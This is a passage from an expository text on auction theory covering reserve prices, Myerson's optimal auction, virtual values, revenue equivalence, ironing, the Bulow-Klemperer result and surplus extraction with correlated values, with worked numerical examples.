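With three bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 100, a reserve of 80 leads to a sale 48.8% of the time. The reserve price contributes 39.04 to the seller's average revenue (80 × 0.488), and second-highest bids above 80 add another 0.72. The total is about 39.8, compared with 50 without a reserve. That reserve earned 10 more from Ann, but over many such auctions it would reduce the seller's revenue by a fifth.

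Subtracting the mean price without a reserve gives the change that the reserve makes:

R(r) − R(0) = ∫ G2(x) dx − r·G1(r), with the integral taken over x from 0 to r

The integral is the average amount by which the second-highest value falls short of r. The seller would gain this amount if every auction still ended in a sale. The last term subtracts r for each auction in which nobody reaches the reserve. Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang (2019), in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise*, define the best reserve as the one that maximises this difference.

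The derivation requires only truthful bidding, not independence, so the formula also holds when private values are correlated or when bidders draw values from different distributions. *Ascending auctions with bidder asymmetries* (Coey, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) relies on this to study timber auctions in which sawmills bid against loggers.

### The same prices with different best reserves

With a reserve price, G2 alone no longer determines revenue. Earlier examples showed that prices spread uniformly between 0 and 1 can come from different groups of bidders. Without a reserve, the seller earns 1/2 on average from each of these groups, but adding a reserve affects revenue differently depending on the group.

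| Bidders | Revenue with no reserve | Revenue with a reserve of 1/2 | Highest revenue with any reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bidders, F(x) = 1 − √(1 − x) | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.603, at r = 2/3 |
| Two bidders who always share one uniform value | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500, at r = 0 |
| One bidder with value 1, one with a uniform value | 0.500 | 0.625 | 1.000, at r = 1 |

When the two values are always equal, a reserve can only lose sales, because there is no gap between the top two bids for the seller to capture. When one bidder always has the value 1, a reserve of 1 lets the seller capture the whole gap without ever losing a sale.

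G1 and G2 together do determine revenue. For a given reserve r, revenue depends only on the part of G2 above r and on G1(r), the chance that nobody reaches the reserve. Revenue is linear in the pair, so a dealer who uses the same reserve on weekdays and at weekends can still average her weekday and weekend revenues, weighted by the share of auctions held at each time.

A seller can earn more by setting a different reserve for each kind of auction than by using one reserve for all of them. Suppose that two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1 in half of auctions and between 0 and 2 in the other half. The best reserves for the two kinds are 1/2 and 1, and a seller who can tell them apart earns 0.625 on average. If she must use one reserve for both, the best is 0.6, which earns her 0.59 on average. Knowing the kind of auction in advance can never hurt her, since she can always use the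 same reserve in both.

### Two uniform bidders

How a reserve changes revenue in a particular auction depends on how many bidders have values above it. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, a reserve of 1/2 has these effects:

| Bidders at or above 1/2 | Probability | What the seller receives | Average change | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | The second-highest value, as before | 0 | 0 |
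| One | 1/2 | 1/2 instead of the lower value | +1/4 | +1/8 |
| Neither | 1/4 | Nothing instead of the lower value | −1/6 | −1/24 |

The contributions add up to 1/12, so expected revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12, or 25%. This example comes from Riley and Samuelson's *Optimal Auctions* (1981), which uses a first-price auction. In that format, the reserve changes the bids. A bidder with value 1 bids 1/2 without a reserve and 5/8 with one, and average revenue is again 5/12. An entry fee of 1/4 would also bring in 5/12, because it is worth paying only for a bidder whose value is at least 1/2.

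The reserve halves the winner's average gain, from 1/3 to 1/6. Half of what the bidders lose goes to the seller. The other half goes to no one, because in a quarter of auctions the item remains unsold and is worth nothing to the seller.

A low reserve carries little risk in this example. At a reserve of 0.1, the expected gain from auctions with exactly one bidder above it is 0.009, while the expected loss from auctions with none is 0.0003. Riley and Samuelson explain why. With a reserve only δ above the seller's own value for the item, the seller loses a sale only if both bidders fall in a strip of width δ. This has a probability of order δ² and costs the seller at most δ, so the expected loss is of order δ³. A gain requires only one bidder in the strip and one above it. This has a probability of order δ and raises the price by at most δ, so the expected gain is of order δ². For small enough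 δ the gain is larger, so a seller should always set a reserve above their own value for the item.

### The best reserve, and why the number of bidders drops out

To find the best reserve, consider raising it from r by a small amount dr. If exactly one bidder's value is above r, the seller collects dr more. The probability of this is G2(r) − G1(r). If the highest value lies between r and r + dr, the seller loses a sale that would have brought in r. With g1 as the density of v(1), the probability of this is g1(r)dr. At the best reserve the two effects balance:

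G2(r) − G1(r) = r·g1(r)

For i.i.d. bidders the left-hand side is n·F(r)^(n−1)·(1 − F(r)) and the right-hand side is r·n·F(r)^(n−1)·f(r). Cancelling the common factor leaves

r = (1 − F(r))/f(r)

The optimal reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. A change in the reserve affects what the seller earns from a given bidder only when all rivals bid below r. This has probability F(r)^(n−1) whether the remaining bidder is above the new reserve or just below it, so the factor cancels. The seller then faces a single buyer, and the best reserve is the price that maximises r(1 − F(r)). Myerson's optimal auction builds on the virtual value at r, r − (1 − F(r))/f(r), which is the difference between the two sides of the condition r = (1 − F(r))/f(r).

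Riley and Samuelson proved this result for a broad family of auctions in which the highest bidder wins. They also let the seller value the item at v0, which adds v0 to the right-hand side. If bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve is 1/2 for a seller who values the item at 0 and 0.7 for one who values it at 0.4.

The best reserve is 1 for both the exponential distribution with mean 1 and the uniform distribution from 0 to 2, although the two gave quite different mean prices earlier. With two exponential bidders, that reserve raises revenue from 0.50 to 0.67.

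The best reserve does not depend on n, so a seller can set it without knowing how many bidders will come. In the earlier example that mixed auctions with two, three and ten bidders, a reserve of 1/2 is best for every auction and therefore for the mixture. It raises average revenue from 0.51 to 0.55.

An exception arises when the condition has several solutions. Riley and Samuelson note that the seller must then compare revenue at each, and the best choice can depend on n. Suppose 60% of bidders have values clustered tightly around 1 and the other 40% around 2. With one bidder, a reserve near 1 earns about 1.00 and one near 2 earns about 0.80. With two bidders, the lower reserve earns about 1.16 and the higher one about 1.28, so adding a second bidder nearly doubles the best reserve.

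Such cases do not arise if the *hazard rate*, f/(1 − F), never falls as the value rises. Golrezaei and colleagues point out that studies of real auction data have found violations of this condition in online advertising.

Laboratory sellers do not follow the rule closely even when it applies. In the experiments of *Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?*, sellers often changed their reserve prices with the number of bidders, although the theory predicts that they should not. Risk aversion, anticipated regret and a tendency to misjudge probabilities each matched some of this behaviour, and regret fitted slightly better than the other two.

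### Why a reserve that is too high usually costs more

The table gives expected revenue for uniform values between 0 and 1, where the best reserve is 1/2 whatever the number of bidders.

| Number of bidders | No reserve | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.798 |

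Setting the reserve 0.25 too high costs the seller twice as much as setting it 0.25 too low when there are two bidders, and about 14 times as much when there are five. The losses differ because the slope of R(r) is n·F(r)^(n−1) times the slope of r(1 − F(r)), and F(r)^(n−1) is small at low reserves and rises with r. A low reserve rarely matters because some rival's bid usually exceeds it, so a seller who omits it loses little. A high reserve often exceeds every bid, and the seller loses the sale.

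When there is little competition, setting the reserve too low can lose more revenue than setting it too high. Suppose that each of two bidders wants the item with probability 0.1, and that an interested bidder's value exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x of at least 1. The best reserve is 1, which earns the seller 0.193 on average. A reserve of 1.5 earns 0.131, and a reserve of 0.5 earns only 0.103. An interested bidder seldom has a rival, so the winner usually pays the reserve, and halving it nearly halves revenue.

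Kim (2013) argues in *Optimal choice of a reserve price under uncertainty* that a seller who is unsure of the revenue curve should take its lopsided shape into account. The seller should choose the reserve with the highest revenue averaged over the curves that the evidence leaves plausible, rather than simply use an estimate of the best reserve. For a seller with several ordinary bidders, this means setting the reserve somewhat below that estimate.

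### Secret and random reserves

In a second-price auction with private values, bidders bid their values whether or not they know the reserve. Riley and Samuelson conclude that a secret reserve earns the same as an announced one. But the seller must be able to stick to the reserve. When no one bids, the seller would like to lower it and try again, and if bidders foresee this, the seller's expected gain falls.

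A random reserve, drawn independently of the bids, also leaves truthful bidding intact. Expected revenue is then the average of R(r) over the possible draws. With two uniform bidders, tossing a coin between reserves of 1/4 and 3/4 earns the average of 0.375 and 0.333, or 0.354. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so a seller who knows G1 and G2 gains nothing by randomising, though a seller who doesn't know them might. Bachrach and colleagues observe that any fixed reserve does badly if many values lie just below it, while a random one spreads that risk over many cutoffs.

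### Reserves in practice

The best-known field test took place at Yahoo, which auctions advertising positions next to search results. Because advertisers compete for several positions at once, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) adapted the theory to that setting in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*. Yahoo had been using a reserve of 10 cents a click for every search term. The experiment covered several hundred thousand terms. Most received new reserves based on estimates of advertisers' values, while a randomly chosen control group kept the old one. Revenue rose substantially under the new reserves, as the theory predicts.

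In a later experiment, Hana Choi and Carl Mela varied the reserves at a major publisher that sells display advertisements through real-time auctions. In *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, they report that reserves raised the publisher's revenue by 35% compared with a reserve of zero, which is more than the 25% gain in the example with two uniform bidders.

They also found evidence that advertisers need to win a minimum number of impressions (single showings of an advertisement) to reach enough people. Unlike bidders in the basic model, an advertiser with such a target does not treat each auction separately. Accounting for these targets when setting reserves raised the revenue gain by another nine percentage points. In a second field experiment, revenue tended to be highest near the reserves their model recommended.

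In *Reserve Price Effects in Auctions*, Choi, Nesheim and Rasul studied 260,000 online used-car auctions in which the reserve jumped when a car's characteristics crossed certain thresholds. By comparing cars on either side of a threshold, they could separate the effect of the reserve from that of the car. A higher reserve brought fewer bidders, more unsold cars and more revenue per car sold. Taking these effects together, they concluded that the auctioneer could not have gained by moving its reserves slightly in either direction.

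Many sellers nevertheless set reserves well below the level given by r = (1 − F(r))/f(r), and correlation between bidders' values is one good reason. Quint shows that, in the usual models of positively correlated values, the best reserve consistent with a given distribution of prices lies between the seller's own value for the item and the best reserve if bidders' values were independent. In the Forest Service timber auctions described earlier, the top two bids were typically very close together, so a reserve could add little to the price. Aradillas-López and colleagues found that the most profitable reserve there was substantially lower than an analysis assuming independent values would suggest.

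Quint lists other reasons to set low reserves, including competing sellers, values that are partly common to all bidders, and bidders who stay away when they expect to gain little. The last of these conflicts with the assumption that n is fixed, so the formula for R(r) leaves out the revenue lost through the fall in bidder numbers in the car auctions.

An announced reserve can also convey information if the seller knows more about the item than the bidders do. *Reserve Price Signaling With Public Information* (2026) models online car auctions in which buyers judge a car's quality partly by its reserve. This gives sellers a reason to set higher reserves, which lowers both their payoff and the chance of a sale. In simulations based on data from a large auction platform, keeping the reserve secret increased both. Riley and Samuelson's result that secrecy makes no difference therefore depends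 on bidders already knowing what the item is worth to them.

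## Myerson's optimal auction and the second-highest bid

With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve raises revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. The seller could also charge for admission, make losers pay, run a lottery among the highest bidders or treat some bidders differently from others. In *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), Roger Myerson worked out the most a seller can earn under any set of rules from bidders who know their own values and take part voluntarily.

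### What truthful bidding costs the seller

Myerson's first step is to narrow the set of auctions the seller must consider. The seller can replace any auction with a *direct* auction, in which bidders report their values and the seller carries out their equilibrium strategies for them. In a first-price auction with two uniform bidders, for example, each bids half their value. In the direct version, the bidder who reports the higher value wins and pays half of it. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium because anyone who could gain by misreporting could also have gained by changing their bid in the original auction. The winner and the payments are the same as before, so a seller loses nothing by considering only direct auctions in which bidders tell the truth, a result known as the *revelation principle*.

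In such an auction, let X(v) be the chance that a bidder who values the item at v wins, and let P(v) be that bidder's average payment, including auctions they lose. Their average gain is U(v) = v·X(v) − P(v).

Suppose a bidder of value 0.8 reports 0.7. They win with the same probability, X(0.7), and make the same expected payment as a bidder of value 0.7, but each win is worth 0.1 more to them, so their expected profit is U(0.7) + 0.1·X(0.7). Reporting truthfully must be at least as profitable, so U(0.8) exceeds U(0.7) by at least 0.1·X(0.7). By the same argument, applied to a bidder of value 0.7 who reports 0.8, U(0.8) exceeds U(0.7) by at most 0.1·X(0.8).

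It follows that X(0.8) is at least X(0.7). In general, a higher value can never mean a lower chance of winning. As the gap between the two values shrinks, the two limits close in on each other, so the slope of U at v is X(v). If a is the lowest possible value, then

U(v) = U(a) + ∫ X(z) dz, taken over z from a to v

P(v) = v·X(v) − ∫ X(z) dz − U(a), over the same range

Once the seller has decided how often each value wins, only the constant U(a) is left to choose. It cannot be negative, or bidders with the lowest value would stay away, so a seller who wants to maximize revenue sets it to zero.

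In the second-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v wins with probability X(v) = v. A bidder with value 0.8 therefore wins 80% of the time and receives an average value of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Their average gain is the integral of z from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.32, so their average payment is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, or 0.40 per win.

### From payments to virtual values

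The seller doesn't know v, so she averages P(v) over the distribution of values. The only awkward term is the double integral

∫ f(v)·[∫ X(z) dz, over z from a to v] dv

Here X(z) counts once for every bidder whose value is above z, and these bidders make up a share 1 − F(z) of the total. Changing the order of integration therefore turns the double integral into ∫ X(z)·(1 − F(z)) dz. (Integrating by parts gives the same result.) With U(a) = 0, the average payment of one bidder becomes

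∫ X(v)·φ(v)·f(v) dv, where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

This φ(v) is the *virtual value*. Adding up all bidders' payments shows that expected revenue equals the winner's average virtual value, counting auctions with no sale as zero.

The term subtracted in φ is the revenue the seller gives up so that bidders with higher values will bid truthfully. If she sells a little more often to bidders with values near v, she collects about v from each extra sale. But every bidder with a higher value now has more to gain by pretending to have value v, so she must charge all of them less. This reduces her expected revenue by (1 − F(v))/f(v) per extra sale.

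For values uniform between 0 and 1, φ(v) = 2v − 1. A bidder with value 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6, and one with value 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4. Selling to a bidder with value 0.3 would bring in a small payment but lower the seller's expected revenue, because the seller would have to charge that bidder less when their value is higher.

### Revenue equivalence

The value distribution F determines the virtual values, so average revenue depends only on who wins for each set of bidder values and on what the lowest-value bidders gain. Two auctions that match on both therefore earn the same average revenue, a result called the *revenue equivalence theorem*.

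Under the standing assumptions, the bidder with the highest value wins in first-price, second-price, Dutch and all-pay auctions, and a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. The seller's expected revenue is therefore E[v(2)], the mean of the second-highest value, in all four, even though only the second-price auction charges the second-highest bid.

The formula for P(v) also gives the bids. With n uniform bidders, X(v) = v^(n−1), so P(v) = ((n−1)/n)·v^n. In an all-pay auction, bidders always pay their bids, so the bid is P(v). In a first-price auction, they pay only when they win, so the bid is P(v)/X(v), or (n−1)/n times the value, as Vickrey found. With two bidders and a reserve of 1/2, X(v) is zero below 1/2, so a bidder with value 1 pays 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, which is the bid in Riley and Samuelson's example.

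The same reasoning applies to a seller with K identical items and bidders who each want one. In a *uniform-price* sale, the K highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid, which is the (K+1)th-highest value. Average revenue is K times the mean of that value. Charging each winner their own bid would earn the same on average, because bidders would bid less. With five bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of the (K+1)th-highest value is (5 − K)/6, so total revenue averages 0.67 with one item, 1.00 with two or three, and 0.67 with four.

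The theorem fails when bidders draw their values from different distributions. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) explains that a bidder whose value is not the highest then sometimes wins a first-price auction, and either the first-price or the second-price auction can earn more. The theorem also fails when bidders are risk-averse, since P(v) is no longer all they care about. A risk-averse bidder bids more in a first-price auction to reduce the risk of losing, but still bids their value in a second-price auction, so the first-price auction earns more.

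### The price and the winner's virtual value

In a second-price auction without a reserve, the winner is the bidder with value v(1). The formula for revenue therefore gives

E[v(2)] = E[φ(v(1))]

For two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1], φ(v) = 2v − 1. The higher value averages 2/3, so its φ averages 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, the mean price found earlier. For exponential values with mean 1, φ(v) = v − 1. The highest of n such values averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, so its φ averages 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is again the mean second-highest bid.

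The winner's virtual value and the price are equal only on average. If values are uniform between 0 and 100, Ann's virtual value is 2 × 100 − 100 = 100, but she pays Ben's 70. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) point out in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that, for any given price, the winner's virtual value equals that price on average. Suppose we know only that the runner-up's value was 70. The winner's value is then uniform between 70 and 100, so the winner's virtual value is uniform between 40 and 100, with an average of 70.

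To see why this works for any F, suppose the seller offers one bidder a price p. The seller earns p·(1 − F(p)) on average, which must equal the sum of the virtual values at all the bidder's possible values above p, weighted by their probability. Dividing by the probability that the bidder's value is above p, 1 − F(p), gives an average virtual value of p.

### The optimal auction

Because revenue is the average virtual value of the winner, no auction can earn more than one that sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeps the item if every virtual value is negative. Bidders would report truthfully under that rule if a higher value never lowers their chance of winning. This holds when F is regular, because the virtual value then never falls as the value rises.

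If the bidders' values are also i.i.d., the bidder with the highest value has the highest virtual value. The winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won, which is the higher of v(2) and the value at which φ is zero. This is a second-price auction whose reserve solves r = (1 − F(r))/f(r), the condition found earlier.

For two uniform bidders, the average of max(2·v(1) − 1, 0) is 5/12, which is also the expected revenue of the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. Admission fees, all-pay rules and lotteries therefore cannot earn more than that auction.

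Like any auction with a reserve, Myerson's optimal auction sometimes leaves the item unsold. Myerson explains why the seller accepts this with an example of a single bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 100. If the seller always sold, the bidder would bid 0 and she would earn nothing. If she refuses to sell for less than 50, she earns 25 on average.

### The marginal-revenue reading

Bulow and Roberts showed that economists already knew the virtual value under another name. Suppose the seller offers one bidder a price and let s be the chance that the bidder accepts. The price that gives this chance is F⁻¹(1 − s), so revenue is

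R(s) = s·F⁻¹(1 − s)

This is the *revenue curve*. If we think of s as the quantity sold, the curve's slope is marginal revenue, the change in revenue from selling slightly more. The slope is the price minus s/f, which equals φ because s = 1 − F at that price.

For uniform values, R(s) = s(1 − s), which rises to 1/4 at s = 1/2 and then falls. The reserve is the price at the peak, where marginal revenue is zero. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defines a regular distribution as one whose revenue curve is concave, meaning that its slope never rises as s increases.

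Designing an optimal auction then resembles the problem of a monopolist who can charge different prices in different markets. The monopolist sells each unit in the market where it adds the most revenue, and the auctioneer treats each bidder as a separate market.

### Unequal bidders

Bulow and Roberts work through an example in which A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's is uniform between 10 and 30. In an ascending auction, B always wins and pays 5 on average. With a minimum bid of 15, B buys three-quarters of the time, and the seller earns 11.25 on average.

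The virtual values are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B, so A's reserve is 5 and B's is 15. If both exceed their reserves, A wins whenever A's value is less than 10 below B's. If A reports 8 and B reports 17, A's virtual value is 6 and B's is 4, so A wins despite having a much lower value. A pays 7, the value at which A's virtual value would have been 4, which is neither the second-highest bid nor a reserve.

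On average this auction earns 12.08. It is hard to charge B a high price when B's value is high, because B can bid as if the value were lower. The risk of losing to A makes that less tempting. Myerson observes that with uniform values, the optimal auction always discriminates in this way against bidders whose highest possible value is greater. Sivan and Syrgkanis (2013), in *Vickrey Auctions for Irregular Distributions*, note that such discrimination is often illegal or impractical.

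### Ironing

When F is irregular, the virtual value decreases over some range of values. Selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value would then sometimes favour a lower-value bidder over a higher-value one, so higher-value bidders would report lower values. Myerson solves this by treating certain neighbouring values as tied.

In another example from Bulow and Roberts, four-fifths of bidders have values spread evenly between 20 and 60, and the rest between 60 and 100.

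| Price offered to one bidder | Chance of sale | Revenue | Virtual value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 | 0.15 | 10.5 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 50 just below, 20 just above |
| 55 | 0.30 | 16.5 | 40 |
| 35 | 0.70 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 | −30 |

The revenue curve has a dent at a price of 60. Charging 60 sells 20% of the time and earns 12 on average. Charging 70 two-thirds of the time and 55 the rest of the time also sells 20% of the time, but earns 12.5. Random prices of this kind replace the dent with a straight line between the points for 70 and 55. The slope of that line is 40, so every bidder with a value between 55 and 70 gets an *ironed* virtual value of 40, which is the average of their original virtual values.

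The optimal auction sells to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value and breaks ties at random. With two bidders, it earns 38.02, while a second-price auction with the best reserve, 35, earns 37.97, so ironing adds only 0.05 here.

It is larger in the earlier example, in which 60% of bidders have values close to 1 and 40% have values close to 2. The best reserve there earned about 1.28 from two bidders. Ironing gives every low bidder a virtual value of 1/3 and leaves the high bidders' virtual value at 2, so the seller should always sell, and the optimal auction earns 0.64 × 2 + 0.36 × 1/3 = 1.40. If both bidders are low, they toss a coin and the winner pays 1. If both are high, they toss a coin and the winner pays 2. If one is high and the other low, the high bidder wins and pays 1.50. The high bidder accepts this price because a bidder who pretended to be low would pay 1 but win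 only half the time, for the same average gain of 0.50.

### One more bidder or a better auction

Finding the best reserve requires knowing F. Bulow and Klemperer asked how much that knowledge is worth compared with attracting another bidder. If F is regular, bidders' values are i.i.d. and no bidder values the item less than the seller does, then a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n bidders.

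A short proof comes from Kirkegaard (2006), in *A short proof of the Bulow-Klemperer auctions vs. negotiations result*. Hartline presents it in this form:

- Consider only auctions that always sell the item. The best of them sells to the highest virtual value, even if it is negative. Since F is regular, that means selling to the highest value, which is what a second-price auction without a reserve does.
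- Now take n + 1 bidders and run the optimal auction among the first n. If the item stays unsold, give it to the last bidder for free. Nobody has a reason to lie, and revenue is the same as in the optimal auction with n bidders.
- This procedure always sells the item, so it cannot earn more than the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders.

When bidders' values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the seller earns more on average by adding one bidder than by setting the best reserve price in each of the following cases. With one bidder, the seller earns 1/4 by setting the best price, compared with 1/3 from two bidders and no reserve. With two bidders, the seller earns 5/12 with the best reserve, compared with 1/2 from three bidders and no reserve. With ten bidders, the seller earns 0.818 with the best reserve, compared with 0.833 from eleven bidders and no reserve.

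Bulow and Klemperer apply this to the sale of companies. In 1993 Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew QVC wanted to bid. Paramount gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and promised it a $100 million fee if another buyer won. Paramount's board argued that shutting out rivals had secured a higher price, but the Delaware courts sided with QVC. By Bulow and Klemperer's analysis the courts were right, because a second serious buyer is worth more than any skill at negotiating with one. Their model takes the extra bidder as given, so it leaves out the drawbacks of a wider sale, such as showing confidential accounts to competitors.

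The extra bidder must also be serious. In the uniform example, if the second bidder is interested only with probability p, the auction earns p/3 on average. To match the 1/4 that the seller expects from offering a single bidder the best price, p must be at least 0.75.

Bulow and Klemperer's result also implies a revenue guarantee for a seller who cannot attract another bidder. Hartline shows that with i.i.d. regular bidders, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue from the same n bidders. In an optimal auction with n bidders, each contributes 1/n of the revenue on average. A seller with n − 1 bidders could therefore earn 1 − 1/n of that revenue by drawing the missing bidder's value at random from the same distribution and keeping the item if that bidder won. The optimal auction with n − 1 bidders earns at least as much, and by Bulow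 and Klemperer's result, a second-price auction with n bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as that. For two bidders, the guarantee is one half, but with uniform values the actual fraction is (1/3)/(5/12), or 80%.

### Where the extra bidder is not enough

The first step of Kirkegaard's proof fails when F is irregular, because selling to the bidder with the highest value then no longer maximizes revenue among auctions that always sell. In the example with values near 1 and 2, the seller earns 1.35 from three bidders without a reserve, less than the 1.40 from two bidders in the optimal auction.

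The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose a bidder's value is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A seller who offers one bidder a price of 1 earns 0.10 on average. An auction with two bidders and no reserve earns only 0.01 on average, because the price is above zero only when both bidders have value 1. Without a reserve, the seller would need at least six bidders to earn more than the posted price does with one.

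Sivan and Syrgkanis argue that irregular distributions are common because bidders often come from distinct groups, such as the younger and older buyers of a tablet computer on eBay. The distribution of values within each group may be regular even when the mixture is not. They prove that if the seller recruits one extra bidder from every group, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least half of what the optimal auction would earn from the original bidders.

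With several items for sale, one extra bidder may not be enough to match the optimal auction, even when F is regular. Bulow and Klemperer extended their result to K items by adding K bidders, and Babaioff, Feng and Luo (2026), in *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions*, give an example where all K are needed. There are two buyers and two items. Each buyer's value exceeds x with probability 1/(x + 1) for x below 5, and is never more than 5. The seller does best by charging 5, which earns 1.67 on average. A uniform-price auction earns an average of 0.97 with one extra buyer and 1.90 with two.

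This case depends on a few buyers having very high values. Babaioff and colleagues show that if the hazard rate never falls as the value rises, a large market with as many items as buyers needs only about 44% more buyers instead of twice as many.

### The premises, and what happens without independence

Myerson's optimal auction assumes, among other things, that bidders are risk neutral, so that a bidder's gain equals v·X(v) − P(v), and that the seller knows F, which she needs to compute the virtual values. A seller might doubt either assumption. An error in F reduces her revenue, but truthful reporting remains optimal for bidders under Myerson's payment rule. A later section covers sellers who know F only through past prices.

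The third premise, independence, matters more than it seems to. Myerson showed this with an example in which two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, with equal probability, and their values match two-thirds of the time. A second-price auction earns 40 without a reserve and 66.67 with a reserve of 100. But with a different mechanism the seller can earn 70, the average of the highest value, leaving the bidders no profit on average.

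She does so by selling the item to a bidder with the highest reported value, at that value, and attaching a bet to every report of 10. A bidder who reports 10 pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other also reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 expects the other to have 100 with probability 1/3, so the bet is worth (2/3) × 15 − (1/3) × 30 = 0. For a bidder whose value is 100, the probabilities are reversed and the bet is worth −15. By reporting 10, this bidder would win the item half the time when the other has 10, paying 90 less than it is worth to them. That gain is worth (1/3) × (1/2) × 90 = 15, which the bet exactly cancels.

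If the values were independent, a bidder's own value would carry no information about the rival's. Any bet that is fair to an honest bidder would then also be fair to one who lies, so the seller would have to leave the bidder an information rent.

Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) shows when such bets are possible. If truthful bidding need only be best for a bidder who expects the others to be truthful, the condition is that the bidder's beliefs about the others at one value are never a weighted average of those at other values. With two possible values, any correlation is enough. The seller's maximum revenue therefore drops suddenly when the correlation disappears. In Myerson's example, it approaches 77.5 as the chance of equal values falls towards one half, but is 75 at exactly one half, where the values are independent.

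Sellers don't do this because the bets are so large. A bidder who values the item at 10 risks losing 30 if the values are equal two-thirds of the time, 111 if they are equal 55% of the time, and 562 if they are equal 51% of the time. Bidders would have to accept these risks because the bet is fair on average.

Economists have found several conditions that rule such schemes out:

- *Losses.* *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is generally impossible if no bidder may end up worse off after the auction than by staying away.
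- *Limited funds or risk aversion.* Either one defeats the result, according to earlier work that *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) summarises. The paper itself proves that full extraction also fails if payments may depend only on the bids, as they do in the usual auction formats.
- *Beliefs that don't reveal values.* Bets separate bidders by what they believe about their rivals, so they cannot separate two bidders who hold the same beliefs but different values. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that full extraction is the exception once the range of possible distributions allows for such bidders and includes all mixtures.

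Myerson's bets have another weakness. If both bidders always report 10, neither gains by reporting truthfully instead, and the seller gives them the item and pays them 20 in total. Myerson gives other payments that rule out this outcome.

The seller can still use correlation without making losers pay. Bulow and Klemperer describe an ascending auction in which the seller waits until one bidder remains, then makes a final offer based on the prices at which the others dropped out. Suppose that values are positively related in a sense called *affiliation*. Giuseppe Lopomo proved that this auction is then the best among those in which losers pay nothing, only the bidder with the highest value can win, and a higher value never lowers the winner's payment. Under the same condition, Bulow and Klemperer show that an ascending auction with one more bidder, no reserve and no final offer earns more.

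## Which shapes leave the most with the winner

When bidders' values are independent, a seller cannot avoid leaving the winner an information rent, and the size of that rent depends on the shape of F. In a second-price auction without a reserve, the rent is v(1) − v(2). An amount x lies between these two values when exactly one bidder's value is above x, which has probability n·F(x)^(n−1)·(1 − F(x)). Adding this up over all x gives the average rent:

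E[v(1) − v(2)] = ∫ n·F(x)^(n−1)·(1 − F(x)) dx

For three bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, this is the integral of 3x²(1 − x), or 1/4. That matches the gap between the average highest value, 3/4, and the average price, 1/2.

The integrand rises with F up to F = (n−1)/n and then falls, so an error in F can raise or lower the estimated rent. This matters for studies such as *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (2026), which uses the identity for winners' rents when the data give only upper and lower bounds on F.

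If F has a density f, the average rent also equals the average of (1 − F)/f at the winner's value, because v(1) has density n·F^(n−1)·f. This ratio is the winner's value minus their virtual value, and it is also the inverse of the hazard rate. How the ratio changes towards the top of the distribution determines whether more competition shrinks the rent.

### Thin and heavy tails

Extra bidders raise the winner's value on average. If (1 − F)/f falls as values rise, as it does for uniform values, the winner's expected rent therefore shrinks as bidders are added. For exponential values the ratio is constant, so the rent stays at the mean of one bidder's value. For heavy-tailed values, the rent grows with the number of bidders.

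A simple heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution with 1 − F(x) = 1/(4x²) for x of at least 1/2. Its mean is 1, and (1 − F)/f equals x/2, so the winner keeps half of their value on average. The table compares it with two others with mean 1. The figure in brackets is the winner's share of the average highest value, which is the whole gain available from the sale.

| Number of bidders | Uniform on 0 to 2 | Exponential | Pareto |
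|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 (50%) | 1.00 (67%) | 0.67 (50%) |
| 3 | 0.50 (33%) | 1.00 (55%) | 0.80 (50%) |
| 5 | 0.33 (20%) | 1.00 (44%) | 1.02 (50%) |
| 10 | 0.18 (10%) | 1.00 (34%) | 1.42 (50%) |
| 50 | 0.04 (2%) | 1.00 (22%) | 3.14 (50%) |

The uniform and Pareto distributions leave the winner the same rent when there are two bidders, but with 50 bidders the Pareto rent is about 80 times as large.

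A different auction would not help the seller in the Pareto case. The virtual value is x − x/2 = x/2, which is positive everywhere and rises with x, so the optimal auction always sells to the bidder with the highest value, as the second-price auction without a reserve does. No auction can collect more than half of the available gain on average, regardless of the number of bidders.

### The equal-revenue distribution

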